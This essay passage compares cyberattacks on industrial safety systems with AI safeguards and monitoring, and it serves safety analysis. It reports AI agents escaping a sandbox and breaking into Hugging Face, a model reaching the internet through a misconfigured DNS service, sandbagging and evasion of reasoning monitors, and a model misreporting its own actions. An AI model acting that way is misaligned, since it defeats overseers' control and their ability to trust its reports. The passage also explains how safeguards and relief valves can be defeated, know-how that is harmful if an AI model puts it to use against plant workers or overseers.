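Schneider recommends upgrading to a newer model, the Tricon CX. Version 11.4 complies with IEC 62443 and adds features to counter the techniques that Triton used. The upgrade removes known weaknesses, but compliance with the standard does not prove that the controller would withstand attackers who had bought one and studied it for a year.

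### Separate or integrated systems

Engineers have long disagreed about how closely to connect the safety system to the normal control system. In a separate design, the safety controllers have their own network and workstation, often from a different manufacturer, and send a few readings to the control system over a limited connection. In an integrated design, the safety and control systems share a network, engineering software and operators' screens, although the safety program still runs on its own certified processors.

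The argument for separation is that an attacker who wants to cause an accident must then break into two systems, and may have to learn two unfamiliar products. Capula lists shared workstations, data exchange and trusted connections as ways one attack can disable both systems.

Supporters of integration reply that plants seldom keep the two systems completely separate, because operators need to see the safety system's readings. Someone then has to build a link between two manufacturers' products, and a custom link may get less testing and fewer updates than a standard one. The team, which is often small, also has to manage two sets of accounts, patches and training. A single well-maintained system might be harder to break into than two neglected ones, and it costs less.

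The Petro Rabigh attack does not settle whether plants should integrate their safety and control systems. The intruders reached both systems even though the safety controllers had their own programming protocol and workstation, so buying separate equipment was not enough. But the main reasons to integrate are to share readings, screens and maintenance effort, and a plant can share readings without also sharing the ability to reprogram the controllers. Sending data out of the safety system over a one-way link, while keeping its workstation and passwords separate, gives operators most of what they want from integration. Giving up some of the savings to do this seems reasonable when the hazard could kill people.

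### Safeguards that no message can alter

Some safeguards contain no program that an attacker could change. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel. If the disc has an area of 10 square centimetres and the spring presses on it with a force of 1,000 newtons, the valve opens when the pressure exceeds 10 bar. To change that limit, someone has to adjust the valve by hand with a spanner.

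A mechanical overspeed trip on a turbine works in a similar way. A spring holds a weighted bolt inside the rotating shaft. Above a certain speed the bolt moves outwards far enough to strike a lever, which releases the mechanism holding the steam valve open. Hardwired relay logic uses electromechanical switches whose function depends on their wiring, so changing the logic means rewiring a cabinet. The timer that EPRI proposed against Aurora attacks can also be this kind of protection, if nobody can adjust it over a network.

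Owners often replaced these devices with electronics because mechanical parts wear and stick, offer little self-diagnosis, and can be hard to test. Testing a mechanical overspeed trip, for example, may require deliberately running the turbine too fast. Each device also responds to only one physical quantity. At Natanz, even a dangerous pressure was far below atmospheric, so an ordinary relief valve venting to the outside would have let air in.

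### A vessel with a software trip and a relief valve

Suppose a vessel normally operates at 6 bar. A safety controller closes the feed valve at 8 bar, and a relief valve opens at 10 bar. The control system lets the pressure rise too far once every ten years. That is close to the lowest failure rate an owner may claim for ordinary control equipment under IEC 61511. Kenexis gives this limit as one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

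The software trip has a 0.005 probability of failure on demand, and the relief valve has a 0.01 probability. If they fail independently, and the vessel bursts whenever both fail, then at 0.1 demands a year random failures cause 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 ruptures a year, or five in a million years.

An engineer might save money by installing a second software trip, with the same PFD of 0.01, instead of the relief valve. The calculated risk from random failure would stay the same. The example also assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an attacker takes over the control system and can reprogram every safety controller on the network.

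| Second safeguard | Ruptures from random failure, per million years | From attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Second software trip | 5 | 1,000 | 1,005 |

With the relief valve, the attack succeeds only if the valve is stuck, which happens one time in a hundred, whereas it always succeeds with the second trip. The hundredfold difference in the attack column does not depend on the assumed attack rate.

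The comparison assumes that the relief valve is large enough. Engineers size it for failures they foresee, such as one feed valve sticking open and supplying 10 tonnes an hour. An attacker could open two feed valves and supply 20 tonnes an hour, and the pressure would keep rising even with the relief valve fully open. The relief valve's PFD against that attack is 1, and the total returns to 1,005. The designer therefore has to size the relief valve for the largest flow that the control system can command, or limit the flow with a fixed restriction in each feed pipe.

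The relief valve's discharge point also matters. Venting hydrogen sulphide into the open air would prevent an explosion but release a poisonous cloud. If the gas goes to a flare to be burned, the flare's controls become another target. An attacker could also disable the protection by remotely closing any motorised valve between the vessel and the relief valve.

### Finding where such safeguards are needed

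Process plants already have long lists of possible accidents from their hazard studies, in which a team works through the design and records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each possible deviation from it. In a security review, a team goes through the list again and asks, for each serious accident, whether someone who controlled the computers could trigger the cause and disable every safeguard. If so, the plant needs a safeguard that the computers cannot affect, or strong security for the equipment involved.

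In the example, an intruder can open the feed valve and change the software trip but cannot alter the relief valve, so the first design passes if the relief valve is large enough. The design with two software trips fails. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis helped develop this approach, the Security PHA (process hazard analysis) Review, and presents it as a practical way to meet the requirements of IEC 61511.

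This approach takes little extra effort because it reuses existing hazard studies, but it also misses whatever they missed. Hazard studies usually consider one deviation at a time, so they may not list a case such as two feed valves opening together. Capula cites research suggesting that conventional studies miss many of the ways an attack on information can lead to unsafe physical actions.

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, developed a more thorough method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a capable attacker will get in, and has four phases:

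1. Managers and engineers pick the few events that would do the organisation the most harm, without first asking how likely an attack is.
2. They map everything on which each event depends, including equipment, suppliers, maintenance contracts and the documents an attacker would need.
3. They plan the attack themselves, step by step, from the attacker's side.
4. They change the plant so that the plan no longer works, preferably through physical engineering, and add detection where they cannot.

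The third phase is the main difference from a hazard review. The method needs experienced specialists and a lot of time, so an organisation can apply it to only a handful of events, and it gives no protection against events left off the first list.

### How far plants have got

HSE's early inspections are the most systematic evidence from Britain. Between November 2017 and May 2018, inspectors visited a small group of volunteer major-hazard operators, apparently eight. According to HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report*, none had fully met all the objectives in OG86. They had done more about technical controls than about management, and least about detecting attacks and recovering from them. Many had given the job to their control and instrument engineers, but few had added staff. HSE expected the rest of the industry to be further behind and thought the industry would need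 many years to manage the risk properly.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes no comparable count. Capula lists weaknesses that assessments of British sites typically find, including engineering workstations protected only by a password, inadequate separation between control and safety networks, outdated firmware, and programs that staff rarely compare with a backup. These resemble the conditions the Triton intruders exploited, but Capula doesn't give the number of sites and has services to sell. The default passwords at the Polish wind and solar farms are firmer evidence of poor practice, but practice at small, unstaffed sites may differ from that at refineries.

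New rules will also reach existing equipment slowly. EN 50742 will not apply to machinery installed before its publication, and IBF Solutions notes that machines often stay in service for 20 years or more.

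## How much skill such attacks need and what AI systems add

The public record from 2007 to 2025 contains only a handful of intrusions that interfered with protective equipment in a working plant or grid. The record may be incomplete, because sabotage can look like ordinary failure, as it first did at Petro Rabigh.

But concealment cannot explain why there have been so few open attacks. Langner could not explain it in 2013 and compared the question to asking why terrorists had not flown airliners into buildings before September 2001. Some groups may have the ability but no reason to use it. Others may lack the skill, and how much they need depends on what they want to achieve.

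An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of damage has to enter the plant's network, take control of the protective device, and understand the process well enough to know what will break. The best-documented intruders got into the networks, but most of them had less success with the other two steps.

| Intrusion | Entering the network | Controlling the device | Causing chosen damage |
|---|---|---|---|
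| Stuxnet, overpressure version | Succeeded, probably through contractors | Designed to take over the protection controllers | Code existed, but its effect is uncertain |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Succeeded | Attack on the relays failed | None reported, and the intent is disputed |
| Triton, 2017 | Succeeded | Loaded code but tripped the plant | No damaging code found |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Succeeded at about 30 sites | Disabled relays in two cases | No attempt reported |

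### Whether one attack can serve many plants

Langner accepts that Stuxnet needed a state's resources for intelligence, infiltration and above all testing, but he argues that later attackers could manage without them by choosing more common targets. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use control products from a few manufacturers, often in nearly identical configurations. An engineer who knows one power station's control system can apply most of that knowledge at another that uses the same product and version. Langner thinks poor pay and shift work make such engineers easy to recruit.

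He adds that the weaknesses last for years because attackers can misuse a controller's normal functions, which the manufacturer cannot quickly patch. Once a specialist has worked out a method, programmers can turn it into a tool for people with much less skill.

In January 2018, a month after Triton became public, Midnight Blue warned against alarmist headlines. It accepted that reaching the safety controller might be relatively simple, but considered the code that does the damage hard to write and reuse. To write it, attackers must learn how the process behaves from stolen documents, diagrams, stored plant data, device settings and network traffic. They must repeat this work for each plant, because even plants that do the same job differ in scale, design and equipment. Midnight Blue credits this point to Marina Krotofil, who analysed Triton for FireEye, and two other researchers.

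Midnight Blue has in mind an attacker who wants to cause a serious accident at one plant, while Langner has in mind one who will accept a less reliable method if it works against many sites at once.

If an attack that nobody has adapted to the site had a 1-in-10 chance of damaging any given plant, it would be a poor weapon against one chosen plant. Used against 30 similar plants, it would damage three on average and have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of damaging at least one. If the chance per plant were only 1 in 100, the chance of damaging at least one would fall to 26%. Both calculations assume that outcomes at different plants are independent. Langner could therefore be right about the overall danger even if Midnight Blue is right about each plant, but only if unadapted attacks work reasonably often.

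The Aurora examples suggest how much local knowledge can matter. If a breaker recloses 0.2 seconds after opening, the generator that speeds up at 15 Hz/s is 108° out of phase and is subjected to 99% of the worst-case torque. EPRI's example generator, which speeds up at 3 Hz/s, is only about 22° out of phase and is subjected to about 29%, by the same formula. Repeated attempts could make up for some of the attacker's ignorance, but each one gives staff and other protective equipment another chance to respond.

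The Polish attack most closely matches Langner's forecast, because the intruders hit about 30 wind and solar farms on one day and partly automated the work. Entering networks and disabling devices therefore proved easy to repeat across many sites. But the intruders made no known attempt to use the disabled relays to cause physical damage, so the attack does not show that causing a chosen kind of damage is equally easy to repeat.

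### The effort behind Stuxnet and Triton

Langner believes Stuxnet's makers had a working test cascade because of both the complexity of the code and the physics of centrifuges. Changing the pressure or rotor speed affects a centrifuge filled with uranium hexafluoride completely differently from an empty one, so the makers could not have tested either attack properly without the gas. He thinks criminals and terrorists could not set up such a test plant.

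Attackers who did not mind being discovered could have avoided the cost of concealment, which he estimated at more than half of the total. But they would still have needed to know the plant in detail, because the overpressure attack worked only on one cascade layout. This supports Midnight Blue's view that such an attack transfers poorly to other targets.

Triton's makers had to reconstruct an undocumented protocol and write an implant for one processor model, but anyone copying them can skip much of this work. Soon after the attack became public, most of the malware, including its general-purpose code for communicating with Triconex controllers, was available from several public sources. Midnight Blue thought this made such an attack "somewhat" easier for a capable attacker, who no longer had to work out the protocol from scratch.

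The laboratory demonstrations with Triton's code support that assessment. Di Pinto and colleagues burst the balloon in their demonstration using a Tricon controller, the manufacturer's engineering software and the intruders' own code. Neither they nor CISA needed access to a petrochemical plant. But both teams started with existing malware, so their success is better evidence of how hard Triton is to reuse than of how hard it was to create.

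The evidence on effort therefore supports Langner's view on controlling devices and Midnight Blue's view on causing the specific damage an attacker wants. Once one group has learned to reprogram a type of controller, others can copy the method. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for learning how a particular refinery would fail.

### AI systems on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack computer networks on their own. It uses cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability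 is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Model | Corporate range | Industrial range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | Not completed |

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of the Cooling Tower test. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

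A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the industrial range in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, this result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

As of July 2026, no other model that AISI had tested had completed Cooling Tower. Anthropic published AISI's findings on Opus 5 that month. In its best attempts, Opus 5 reached three of the range's five flags, hidden markers that record an attacker's progress. On average, it got further than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, but not as far as Mythos Preview. AISI found the three models similarly capable on its cyber tests overall, so success at corporate intrusion does not reliably predict success on the industrial range. AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about whether Opus 5 could attack industrial systems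 by itself.

The ranges are easier to attack than real networks. Each attempt starts with the model already inside the network and with a stated objective, so the results don't measure whether it can choose a target or break in from outside. The software records suspicious activity, but nobody responds to it. AISI has built a harder corporate range with antivirus software on every computer and signed network traffic, but without active defenders. By July no model had completed it, though Opus 5 had reached step 22 of 23.

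The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and expects a higher limit would improve the results.

A test network without active defenders can resemble a real target. At Petro Rabigh, nobody followed up the early warnings, and the intruders used stolen passwords and badly configured firewalls to reach the engineering workstation. AISI's corporate network results are good evidence that current models can help with that kind of work. AISI judges that Opus 5 could attack a small, weakly protected company network once inside it, and that the two Mythos models are similarly capable.

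### From network intrusion to a safety system

Neither AISI nor Anthropic reports that an AI model has defeated a safety instrumented system. AISI's published results describe the Cooling Tower range as an industrial control system and do not mention a separate safety controller with voting processors, or a relief valve. A model that completes the range can carry an attack through to simulated industrial controls, but it may not be able to disable independent protection as well, or keep a plant running while doing so.

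AI models have become very good at turning a software flaw into a working attack, a skill that helps in controlling a device. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had done this in 245 of 250 trials with flaws in an older version of Firefox. The trials left out some of the browser's normal defences. All four capability tests in that report used open-source software, whereas a safety controller runs the manufacturer's closed firmware on specialised hardware.

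A failed attempt also has no consequences in such a test. Mythos 5.1 fell short of a full attack in 2% of the Firefox trials. On a live safety controller, one failure could shut down the plant and expose the intruders, as happened with Triton. Attackers could reduce this risk by practising on their own controller, if they could get the right model and software version.

AISI's shorter tests include reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. This is closer to what Triton's makers had to do with the Tricon's protocol. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and developing Triton presumably took far longer.

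Attacking many industrial devices takes none of this skill. The Tricon accepted programs without checking who had sent them, and the Polish relays had default passwords. An AI system could speed up the search for such devices, but ordinary intruders could already attack them.

Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk categories for cyberattacks. Models in that category can give useful technical help with known methods, but large operations still depend on people. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is getting closer to the upper category, in which a model conducts whole operations alone and develops new methods. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and the categories cover cyberattacks in general rather than attacks on industrial plants specifically.

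The published tests provide the least evidence about how well models understand the industrial process. Midnight Blue's argument that attacks scale badly depends on how much skilled labour each plant requires. Much of that labour consists of reading documents, diagrams and recorded data, which a language model might do faster than a person. If so, each plant would still need its own study, but the study could become quick enough to repeat at many sites. This is plausible, but neither AISI nor Anthropic reports a test of whether a model can work out from a plant's records how to cause a chosen accident despite the plant's safeguards.

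An AI system also cannot study records that the attackers have not stolen, and even stolen records may be wrong. Engineers change equipment without updating the drawings, and a valve may behave differently from its specification. Stuxnet's makers knew Natanz in detail and, if Langner is right, still had to test their attack on real centrifuges filled with gas. Attackers who planned something similar with an AI model would need a test plant or an accurate simulation to find out whether the plan worked.

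## What the attacks imply for AI safeguards

AI developers also cite measured failure rates as evidence that their safeguards work. These safeguards address both misuse, where a person tries to get harmful help from a model, and misaligned behaviour, where the model does something its developer did not intend. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

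### Failure rates from tests

A filter is typically a small model that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Developers test it on a fixed set of harmful requests and measure its miss rate, the share it lets through. They can measure a model's own behaviour in much the same way. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training its o3 model not to take "covert actions", meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the figures could be misleading because models were getting better at recognising tests.

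A valve cannot change its behaviour during a test, so a valve test at Natanz could give false reassurance only because Stuxnet left the valves working until it attacked. An AI model that recognises tests could behave differently during them, giving the same false reassurance without any intruder.

Tests also cover only the failures that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on long tasks. When staff began using it, it failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and later restored limited access.

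### Three filters that each miss 1 in 100

Suppose a developer passes every request through three filters, each of which misses 1 in 100 harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the chance that a harmful request passes all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. If all three miss the same requests, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with one filter.

Real filters probably fall in between, because developers may train them on similar examples or build them from the same base model. The table applies the reliability formulas for common-cause failures to shared misses, with β as the share of each filter's misses that all three have in common. The last column gives the number of different harmful requests someone must try for a 50% chance of getting at least one through, if each is drawn at random from the same mix.

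| β | Harmful requests that pass, per million | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 690,000 |
| 1% | 101 | 6,900 |
| 5% | 501 | 1,400 |
| 15% | 1,501 | 460 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 69 |

When the filters share only 5% of their misses, they let through 500 times as many harmful requests as expected if they failed independently. Developers can measure this overlap much more easily than plant engineers can, by running all three filters on the same requests. But confirming a failure rate as low as 1 in a million would take about three million harmful requests without a single failure. If none of 10,000 harmful requests gets through, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence.

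Multiplying miss rates also assumes that each layer can stop a harmful request by itself, which is not true of every monitoring system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers check a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators examine only what the classifiers pass on, they can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch anything the classifiers missed. Two such stages that each miss 1 in 100 would together miss about 2 in 100, because their miss rates add up like the failure probabilities of a sensor, a controller and a valve in series.

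An opponent does better than any of these figures suggest, because they can use what they learn from each refusal to choose the next attempt. Once a request gets through, they can reuse it or share it, and the miss rate for that request is 100%.

Developers can respond, though, for example by blocking an account after ten attempts. If β is 100%, the chance of success from that account is then about 10%, although the opponent may open another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes several such responses. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) that worked in earlier testing, and uses other AI models to search for new ones. It also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high-risk. The time and skill an expert team needs to get past the safeguards would be a better measure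 of protection against an opponent than a miss rate on a fixed test set, which does not show how well such responses work.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The control program at Natanz responded correctly to pressure readings that Stuxnet had supplied. A monitor for an AI system should likewise not depend on signals that the system can alter.

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour, since a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves the plan out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring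 valuable but "fragile".

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which it took as support for chain-of-thought monitoring. Astra, released in September, was much better at this, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately do badly) in an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

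These results mainly show what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mostly on tasks that need little reasoning. On harder tasks, it may still have to write down steps that a monitor can read. Even so, a property that OpenAI had cited as reassuring weakened considerably within months.

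Besides written reasoning, OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each piece of text. A model probably has less control over these than over its words, but they still come from the model, so they are not a fully independent measurement. A record of the model's actions is more independent if the model cannot change it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping such records in storage that nobody can overwrite. But these records would not reveal sandbagging, because they don't show whether the model could have done better.

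OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave out the suspicious words but keep the behaviour. When OpenAI's leaders later proposed limits on AI capabilities, they suggested that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

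### Shared changes, false agreement and settings

A single change can compromise every redundant copy of a system, as when one download carried Triton to all three processors. Copies of an AI model run on identical weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a request that makes one copy misbehave will probably work on the others, including any copy assigned to check the rest.

OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection to depend less on any one of them, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Different kinds of safeguard are less likely to fail together than copies of the same one, but they may still share a source of data. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, outside researchers found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of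 OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaw.

False data injection attacks on power grids showed that measurements can be consistent with each other and still be false. A monitor that compares a model's reasoning with its answer has the same weakness as the grid's error check, because it tests only for agreement. A sandbagging model could write plausible but faulty reasoning that leads to the wrong answer, and the monitor would find no mismatch.

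An independent measurement of one voltage angle can expose the false readings on a grid, and a log of an AI model's actions can expose some kinds of deception. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Checking the model's claims against a log would expose that kind of lie. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to expose because the developer of a new model has no independent measurement of how well it could have done.

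Maintenance settings are part of the safeguard, as the default passwords at the Polish wind and solar farms showed. The same is true in AI development. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got past its isolation and reached the internet through a badly configured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors still flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

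What a monitor covers is also a setting. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it has since extended that monitoring to much more. Coverage can matter more than the miss rate. If a monitor misses 1% of the misbehaviour in the activity it checks but covers only 80% of a company's AI activity, and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest, about 21% of all misbehaviour goes undetected.

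### Safety cases and opponents

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that an AI system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and deploy.

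A safety case can include evidence that a failure rate leaves out, such as the results of attempts to break the safeguards. Whether it accounts for attackers depends on its assumptions. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out its ability to sandbag tests or undermine monitoring. Their starting assumption is similar to that of Idaho National Laboratory's method for industrial plants, which assumes that a capable attacker will get in.

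OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

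The guidelines treat the model as a possible opponent. The Indian Express reports that developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandboxes meant to contain it. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which work cannot proceed. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone other than the safety case's author must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. A PFD calculation has no equivalent rule, since a newly discovered vulnerability does not change the result.

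The guidelines are weaker on unfamiliar behaviour. Bu writes that monitors must have high recall for known types of misbehaviour, meaning that they catch a large share of cases, but this is again a rate measured on failures someone has already identified. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, and agents in a recording cannot change their behaviour to avoid detection.

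The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not deal with misuse by the public after release. Mowshowitz was not sure they would be enough, but he thought they would be far better than current practice if fully implemented.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

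1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, the second could be weaker, and finding no attempts at subversion is weak evidence for the third. The results for Astra cast doubt on the fourth claim for at least some tasks, so the safety case should not count the other three as separate layers of assurance.

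### Differences between AI models and industrial plants

Unlike an intruder in a safety controller, an AI model may not be an opponent. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on internal coding work, and monitors flagged it for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra. A model that rarely tries to misbehave could be safer overall even if monitors would find its misbehaviour harder to catch.

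The comparison is less clear, however, to the extent that the flags relied on reading the model's reasoning. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 90 cases, while a newer one misbehaves 60 times and they catch 45. The number of flags has halved, but undetected cases have risen from 10 to 15. These figures are invented, and the other tests suggest that at least part of Astra's improvement is real.

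Misuse of AI models resembles the industrial attacks more than misaligned behaviour does. A person who wants harmful help from a model chooses a target, adapts to refusals and can share a method that works. Misaligned behaviour may begin with an ordinary request, so a filter for harmful requests may have nothing to block. AI developers also have advantages over plant owners, because they can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, measure its internal activity and retrain it. The engineers at Petro Rabigh could not have repeated the intrusion to see what the attackers would do next.

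Many industrial processes have an obvious safe state, but AI systems often do not. Pausing a training run comes close, because the main loss is time. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, and that it has built a control that stops further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. An agent moving a company's records is harder to stop safely, because stopping it halfway could leave both the old and new copies incomplete. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Stopping a model that is defending a system would remove a protection, as shutting off emergency cooling would in a plant.

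Someone or something also has to decide to stop the model. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The decision could take an hour, far longer than the 35 seconds needed to carry it out. An hour would have been enough in the Hugging Face incident. But the Aurora attack succeeded because it was faster than the relays' delay, and a fast enough agent could likewise act before staff pause it.

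Failure rates remain useful for ordinary errors, such as an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file. If this happens in 1 of every 1,000 realistic test tasks, a company that gives the agent 10,000 similar tasks should expect about ten wrong deletions and can plan its backups accordingly. But these failures are systematic, so the rate depends on which tasks people give the agent, and the company has to measure it again when the tasks change.
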